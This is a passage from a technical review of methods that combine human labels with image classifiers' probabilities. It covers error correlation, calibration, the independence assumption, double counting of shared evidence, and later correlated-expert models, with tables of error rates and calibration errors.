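| Person | 4.77 | 1.13 | 2.80 |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.40 | 2.20 | 3.63 |
| ResNet-164 | 6.10 | 3.33 | 5.77 |
| ResNet-110 | 11.57 | 3.73 | 7.73 |

DenseNet-BC's labels were more accurate than the person's, but the person's labels improved accuracy more when combined. Of the 20 such pairings of networks across both datasets, 17 were less accurate than the better network alone, and the other three gained less than 0.2 points.

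Kerrigan and colleagues suspect that two networks make mistakes that are too similar, which would explain a small gain but not a loss. Someone who always knew which of PreResNet-164 and ResNet-164 to believe would have had an error rate of 3.33%, so a gain of two points was possible, but the rule lost 0.4. This is likely because the second network's label matters most when the first network has low confidence, and a similar network is also likely to be wrong on those images. The confusion matrix contains only the second network's average reliability, so the rule gives its label too much weight on those images.

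### People and networks in pairs

In a 2022 study by the same group, Steyvers and colleagues measured this similarity directly and also used people's confidence ratings. They dropped the assumption of conditional independence. In their model, each person or network has a hidden score for every class. The score tends to be higher for the true class, and two partners' scores can be correlated. A network's scores are reflected in its probabilities, but a person's are reflected only in their label and confidence rating. The group used five networks, each retrained to four different degrees on distorted images, and compared person-network pairs with pairs of people and pairs of networks.

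For the least distorted images, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found much the same ordering on test items about AI safety, with a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and those of a language model, and 0.60 between the errors of two language models, Sonnet and Gemini.

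Because the correlation between people and networks is low, a mediocre partner of the other kind can help more than a good partner of the same kind. Steyvers and colleagues found that adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the network was less accurate than people. A person could also help a network that was more accurate than they were. But AlexNet, the weakest case, was sometimes so inaccurate that two people did better than a person paired with it.

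They derived a condition for when the mixed pair wins. Let a_H and a_M be how far the person's and the network's scores for the true class stand above their scores for the others, measured in units of the scores' spread, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. The strength of the pair is r, where

r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ²)

and a pair with a higher r is more accurate. For two equally able partners this simplifies to 2a²/(1 + ρ), so a high correlation hurts pairs of the same kind. The mixed pair has to have a higher r than both of them.

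In the data, the correlations are roughly 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. With these values, the mixed pair is more accurate than either other pair if a_M is between 0.79 and 1.39 times a_H. With sixteen classes, a person who is right 80% of the time would need a network that is right between about 64% and 96% of the time. If the person and the network were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between 0.48 and 2.43 times a_H. In 320 comparisons on the actual data, the mixed pair also needed partners of similar ability to win.

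The formula also helps explain the 2021 results. If ρ equals the weaker partner's a divided by the stronger partner's a, then r equals the stronger partner's a, and the weaker partner adds nothing. This happens at a lower correlation when the partners are more unequal.

The 2022 study also measured how much it helps to know which classes the human and the network each get wrong, which P+L models with its confusion matrix. Without human confidence ratings, adding a class-by-class error model raised accuracy from 92.5% to 92.8% on the least distorted images and from 70.7% to 73.8% on the most distorted. Over all conditions, the error model helped about as much as the human ratings, and the network's confidence scores helped about two and a half times as much as either.

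### Beyond photographs

Both datasets consist of photographs, and Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the gains might not carry over to other tasks. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tried a related method on text. The task was to tell a published neuroscience abstract from a copy in which GPT-4 had changed the results. Each of 171 neuroscientists judged three abstracts and rated their confidence. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Each model chose the version whose text it predicted better, and the difference in how well it predicted the two versions served as its confidence.

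The method is a logistic regression with one weight for each team member. A member's choice sets the sign of their contribution, and their confidence sets its size. Unlike P+L, the method requires a confidence rating from the person and has no confusion matrix. It fits all the weights together, like the logistic regression in the 2021 paper, and it works with more than two members.

Adding a person improved every team of one, two or three language models, although people were slightly less accurate than the models. A person and a model also did better than two models. When Yáñez and colleagues removed the confidence ratings, teams with a person were no longer reliably better than teams without one. The conditions favoured mixed teams, because the researchers deliberately chose models and abstracts for which the gap between people and machines was small.

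They also ran their method on ImageNet-16H, and two results differed from the earlier ones. First, on the least distorted images, pairs of networks were more accurate than either network alone. Combining networks can therefore improve accuracy if the weights are learned jointly, so the losses in the 2021 control must be partly due to the rule used there. Second, confidence made no difference for teams of people and networks, whereas Steyvers and colleagues had found that the networks' confidence helped more than anything else. Yáñez and colleagues point out that the networks' scores were nearly all high. Their formula may also be part of the reason, because it counts a class that the network didn't choose as negative evidence in proportion to its probability. A close runner-up therefore gets a lower score than a class with almost no probability.

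*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain on a wider range of tasks. The study used the AI's confidence to decide which cases to hand to people, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, about the same share as for VGG-19 on the least distorted photographs (8.2%), where P+L cut the errors by more than a third. The important difference is that the AI in the newer study was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. P+L would have the same problem with such an AI, since it uses the model's confidence to decide when the person's label should override the model's.

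## Whether calibration and independence hold

The combination rule assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated and that the person's answer and the model's output are independent once the true class is known. Neither assumption held exactly in the 2021 experiments, yet the rule made fewer mistakes than the person or the model alone. The violations matter less for this result than for the probabilities the rule produces and for how it might perform with other people and models.

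### Why confidence matters

Suppose two models both mistake a bear for a dog. The first gives dog a probability of 0.60 and bear 0.40, and the second gives dog 0.99 and bear 0.01. A person then answers "bear", which is 18 times as likely for a bear as for a dog. That is enough to outweigh the first model's odds of 1.5 to one in favour of dog, but not the second model's odds of 99 to one, so the rule corrects only the first model's mistake. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different error rates when combined with human labels, which is why changing only the temperature changed the joint error rate in the 2021 experiment.

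Theorem 1 turns this into a lower bound on accuracy. The joint answer should be right at least as often as r_m, the model's odds for the true class, exceeds 1/r_h, where r_h = φ(h|y) / (1 − φ(h|y)). The bound can fail because 1 − φ(h|y) can be smaller than the person's entry for a wrong class, as in the previous section's bear-and-dog example (0.70 against 0.90). The published supplement doesn't correct the proof.

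The bound holds if 1 − φ(h|y) in r_h is replaced with the sum of φ(h|k) over the wrong classes. No wrong class can have an entry above that sum or a model probability above 1 − m_y, so the rule picks the true class whenever r_m exceeds the new 1/r_h. In the example, when the person calls a bear a dog, the model odds must now exceed 0.90/0.30 = 3 to guarantee success. They are only 2.45, so the guaranteed accuracy falls from 97% to 76%, which is exactly the accuracy the rule achieves.

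With two classes, the repaired bound always equals the accuracy, apart from ties. Kerrigan and colleagues say the same of their own bound, but that is guaranteed only if the person is equally accurate on both classes. Their appendix contains a correct inequality that uses the largest wrong entry instead of 1 − φ(h|y), but they present it as a less interpretable side result.

Neither version of the theorem requires the model to be calibrated. The theorem therefore explains why confidence matters, but it doesn't show that calibrated confidence is best. That second point follows from Bayes' theorem, but only if independence holds.

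### How well calibrated the models were

In the temperature experiment, Kerrigan and colleagues compared a calibrated VGG-19 with an overconfident and an underconfident copy of it on the least distorted images. The three models' expected calibration errors were 1.65%, 8.94% and 17.93%, respectively, and the calibrated model worked best in combination with human labels. The same was true for ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10H, where the errors were 0.91%, 3.35% and 15.99%.

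The models behind the paper's main calibration results were less well calibrated. Temperature scaling with 5,000 labels only reduced VGG-19's ECE on the same images from 8.54% to 7.15%. A single temperature can do much better, since the ECE in the temperature experiment was 1.65%. The cause is probably the prior on the temperature, which the released code weights as heavily as all 5,000 examples together. So the ImageNet-16H results show that the combination can work with a poorly calibrated model, but not how well it would work with a calibrated one.

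### How dependent people and networks are

To test independence, Kerrigan and colleagues measured conditional mutual information, which is how much the model's top answer reveals about the person's label when the true class is already known. It is zero if the two are independent. They found 0.03 to 0.04 bits on CIFAR-10H and 0.12 to 0.36 bits on ImageNet-16H, where it rose with distortion. They concluded that there was little or no dependence on CIFAR-10H and weak dependence on ImageNet-16H. A second test, of whether the model gave the true class a higher probability when the person was right, led to the same conclusion.

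The CMI figures are hard to interpret, though, because chance coincidences push estimates made from counts above zero even when the answers are independent. With 2,200 test entries in sixteen equally common classes, and the error rates of the person and VGG-19 at the highest distortion, the estimate would average roughly 0.4 bits if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. That is more than the measured 0.31 bits. Real mistakes fall into fewer classes, which lowers this average, but much of the rise in CMI with distortion could still be an artefact of the estimation.

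On CIFAR-10H the problem is the opposite. Both sides are right so often that even strong dependence between their mistakes adds little to the CMI. The error counts from the paper's control experiment with pairs of networks show the dependence more directly:

| Images | Model | CMI (bits) | Model's error rate when the person is right | Model's error rate when the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
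| CIFAR-10H | PreResNet-164 | 0.043 | 4.4% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10H | DenseNet-BC | 0.030 | 2.7% | 13% |
| ImageNet-16H, 80 | VGG-19 | 0.119 | 9.1% | 31% |
| ImageNet-16H, 125 | VGG-19 | 0.314 | 14% | 33% |

PreResNet-164 is more than five times as likely to be wrong when the person is wrong as when the person is right. The independence assumption allows for some of this, because some classes can be harder than others for both. But both are wrong on 1.13% of the photographs, and that figure would be 0.25% if their mistakes were unrelated. Hard classes alone could explain the difference only if nearly all the mistakes fell in about two of the ten classes. Some individual photographs are probably hard for both.

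This is also the pair for which P+L removed the largest share of errors, 47%. When the person is wrong, the network is right about three times in four, so combining the two can correct many of the person's mistakes.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose there are only two classes, and the model rightly gives "bear" a probability of 0.70. A person who is 80% accurate on each class looks at the same blurry outline, uses exactly the same information as the model, and also says "bear". Their answer adds nothing, so the probability should stay at 0.70. But the rule gives

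0.80 × 0.70 / (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.90

The answer is still "bear", but the rule now gives it too high a probability. If the person says "dog" instead, the rule lowers the probability of "bear" to 0.37 and chooses "dog", even though "bear" is the better answer. Double counting can therefore worsen calibration and, when the person and the model disagree, also reduce accuracy.

The calibration results on ImageNet-16H are what one would expect if this happens often on distorted images. These are the ECEs in percent, after fitting with about 5,000 labels:

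| Distortion | VGG-19 alone | VGG-19 with person | GoogLeNet alone | GoogLeNet with person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.15 | 4.01 | 4.52 | 3.07 |
| 95 | 7.26 | 4.56 | 5.76 | 4.32 |
| 110 | 7.24 | 6.07 | 5.34 | 5.98 |
| 125 | 7.29 | 8.46 | 6.54 | 7.98 |

The combination is worse calibrated than the network alone in three of the eight cases, although it is more accurate in all eight. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the combinations are systematically better calibrated.

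With only ten labels, the ECE at the highest distortion is even higher, at 10.21% with VGG-19 and 11.33% with GoogLeNet. Part of the reason may be the prior on the confusion matrix. If the prior is set to 75% accuracy, as in the released script, it is too high for people who are right only 60% of the time. With 5,000 labels there are about 300 for each class, so the prior has little effect.

Fitting a second temperature to the joint probabilities cut the ECE at the highest distortion from 8.46% to 4.49% with VGG-19 and from 7.98% to 3.37% with GoogLeNet. This is consistent with overconfidence from double counting, but some of the error must come from the networks, which were already poorly calibrated. The second temperature uses the same labelled examples and is worth fitting for anyone who needs the joint probabilities, not just the joint answer.

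### The critique of June 2026

Nalisnick and colleagues studied theoretically how the rule affects calibration. They describe a predictor by how it groups the inputs. A model might put all foggy pictures of large animals in one group and give each of them the same probabilities. It is calibrated for that grouping if the probabilities for each group match the true class frequencies in that group. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that the person also groups the inputs, and that the person's answers within each group are random draws from its true class frequencies. For pictures from a group that is 70% bears, the person would therefore say "bear" 70% of the time.

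Their Theorem 3.3 is favourable to the 2021 method. If the two groupings are independent once the true class is known, and the model is calibrated for its own grouping, the rule gives the correct probability of each class given the person's label and the model's group. The joint prediction therefore keeps the model's calibration.

According to Proposition 3.4, the combination rule loses information from the person. Suppose the person can tell clear pictures from foggy ones and the model can't. The person's label "dog" is much more reliable on a clear picture, but the confusion matrix contains only their average reliability. The rule therefore gives the same probability in both cases, which is too low for clear pictures and too high for foggy ones.

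Nalisnick and colleagues prove the same thing for the best possible way of combining one label with the model's output, so the weakness isn't specific to the confusion matrix. In their simulations, this combination's ECE, measured within the person's groups, was 0.09 when the person and the model used related information and 0.14 when they used independent information. The loss comes from asking for a single label. Asking for several independent answers to the same picture would recover the missing information, but would require more labelling.

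Proposition 3.5 is a more specific objection. Suppose the model already gives the true probability of every class for every image. A person who sees only the same image can't add anything, so the rule should leave the model's probabilities alone. It changes them anyway, because it multiplies them by the entries in the person's row of the confusion matrix, which differ between classes. A second model trained to combine the two could learn to ignore the person, but P+L can't, because it estimates the confusion matrix from the person's record alone, without checking whether the label adds anything to this model.

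No real network, including VGG-19, is perfect in this way, but the proposition points to a problem that could grow as models improve. The rule counts information twice when the person and the model both use it, and a better model may use more of the person's information.

### Does the best-calibrated model make the best partner?

Nalisnick and colleagues tested their theory by repeating the temperature experiment on the least distorted ImageNet-16H images. They varied VGG-19's temperature in steps and combined each version with one human label per image. The best-calibrated version never gave the best result. The joint answer was most accurate when the model's own ECE was 0.22, the joint ECE was lowest when the model's ECE was 0.10, and the joint log-likelihood of the true classes was highest when the model's ECE was 0.12. On each measure, at least three better-calibrated versions did worse.

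This seems to contradict the 2021 result, in which a calibrated VGG-19 worked better in combination with human labels than an underconfident one with an ECE of 0.18. If the network in the newer test was about as accurate as the 2021 one, which had an 11% error rate, then the version with an ECE of 0.22 must also have been underconfident, because overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE higher than the error rate. Strong underconfidence would then have helped in the newer test, although it hurt in the 2021 one.

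The two set-ups differ in ways that could explain this. Nalisnick and colleagues took the network's outputs from the public release of the dataset, so their version of VGG-19 may be different. They also describe the confusion matrix as plain proportions, without the 2021 prior. Each run tests on only about 360 photographs (30% of 1,200), so a single photograph changes the accuracy by almost 0.3 points. If the error rate changes little over a wide range of temperatures, the position of its lowest point could easily be due to chance. The 2021 comparison highlights only three temperatures, two of them extreme, so it is weak evidence that the calibrated one is exactly the best.

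If the human and the model share evidence, it would make sense for the best temperature to be somewhat above the calibrated one, because a higher temperature gives the model less weight and can partly make up for counting that evidence twice. One could choose the temperature that gives the best joint answers on labelled examples, instead of the one that calibrates the model alone. Logistic regression already does something similar, which may partly explain why it overtook P+L on the distorted photographs.

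The experiment is a poor test of Proposition 3.5, though, because changing the temperature doesn't change which images the model can tell apart. The person and the model are therefore equally dependent at every temperature. Testing whether better models combine less well with a person under this rule would require comparing networks that differ in how much information they extract from the image.

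### When the person sees something else

A second experiment did vary how much information the two sides shared. Nalisnick and colleagues used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images that come with the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion. The model, a ResNet-18 network, saw only the image. Other models played the part of the person:

| What the simulated person used | Which version of the model made the best partner |
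|---|---|
| age, sex and location only | the best calibrated, on all three measures |
| the image, age, sex and location | the third-best calibrated |
| the image only, through the same network | the worst calibrated for accuracy, the fifth-best calibrated for ECE and log-likelihood |

(A fourth simulated person used a weaker network that saw only a smaller version of the image.)

In the last row of the table, the person's labels are random draws from the same network's probabilities, so they can only add noise. The worst-calibrated version probably did best because it was so overconfident that the labels had little effect on the combined prediction. On ImageNet-16H, underconfidence seems to have helped instead. So when the two sources share evidence, which way to adjust the temperature depends on which source has more information to add.

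The first row supports the 2021 method where its independence assumption is plausible. Pairing a doctor who knows the patient's history with a model that sees only the scan is closer to this case than pairing two observers of the same photograph. But a logistic regression on three facts is a very simple stand-in for a doctor, and a real doctor would also look at the lesion, as in the second row.

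### Living with dependence, or modelling it

Kerrigan and colleagues defend the assumption of conditional independence by citing a 2006 paper by Ludmila Kuncheva, which found that a model that makes this assumption can still choose the best class when it is false. In the double-counting example, the rule gives 0.90 instead of 0.70 when the person and the model agree, but "bear" is the right choice either way. This defence supports the rule's answers but not its probabilities, and it shows only that the rule *can* choose well. When the rule combined two similar networks, it usually did worse than the better one.

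Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers also point out that their combinations outperform both the person and the network alone, even though the method ignores dependence between the two. This is the stronger argument, at least for photographs and networks like theirs. They wanted a simple method, and a joint model of the person and the network would need more assumptions and parameters.

The same group has since built such models. Steyvers and colleagues (2022) included a correlation between the person and the network. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, including Smyth and Steyvers, 2025) extended the idea to several experts who differ from one another.

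Their goal, however, is to predict what a group of experts would decide by vote while asking as few of them as possible. For example, a hospital with five radiologists might treat their majority opinion as the truth but be unable to afford five readings of every X-ray.

In the model, each expert has a hidden list of class probabilities for every image, and their label is a random draw from it. The model converts these lists and the classifier's into log-ratios, which it treats as jointly following a multivariate normal distribution. The covariance matrix describes how strongly each expert's view of each class correlates with the other experts' and the classifier's. If two radiologists nearly always agree, the second one's label adds little information to the first's.

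For each new image, the method estimates how much each remaining expert's answer would reduce uncertainty about the vote, and selects the expert whose answer would reduce it most. It stops when the estimated chance of a wrong prediction falls below a chosen limit. It updates its estimates as it goes.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists and on colon images labelled by three pathologists. To predict every vote correctly, it needed an average of 2.55 queries per X-ray, 19% fewer than the 3.16 needed by an adapted version of an earlier method whose predictions treat experts as interchangeable. On the colon images, it needed 1.58 queries instead of 1.82, or 13% fewer. Its estimates of its own error were also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error below 1%.

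An adapted version of the 2021 method never predicted the outcome of every vote correctly, even after asking all the experts. This is weak evidence against the independence assumption, because the method weighs the experts' reliability instead of counting their votes. It can therefore side with one expert against two, which counts as a mistake when the majority is defined as correct. The savings over the earlier method also don't show how much modelling the correlations helped, because the earlier method differed in other ways too. It usually asked the experts with the best record first, but its predictions ignored which expert had given each answer.

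Modelling dependence in this way takes many more parameters. For one person and one classifier with sixteen classes, the normal distribution has 30 dimensions, so it needs 30 means, 30 variances and 435 correlations. That makes 495 parameters, compared with 257 for P+L. Kelly and colleagues used at most four classes, merging those of CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H into three, and they suggest that larger problems may need a simpler covariance matrix. Ten labelled examples are too few to estimate hundreds of correlations without relying almost entirely on a prior.
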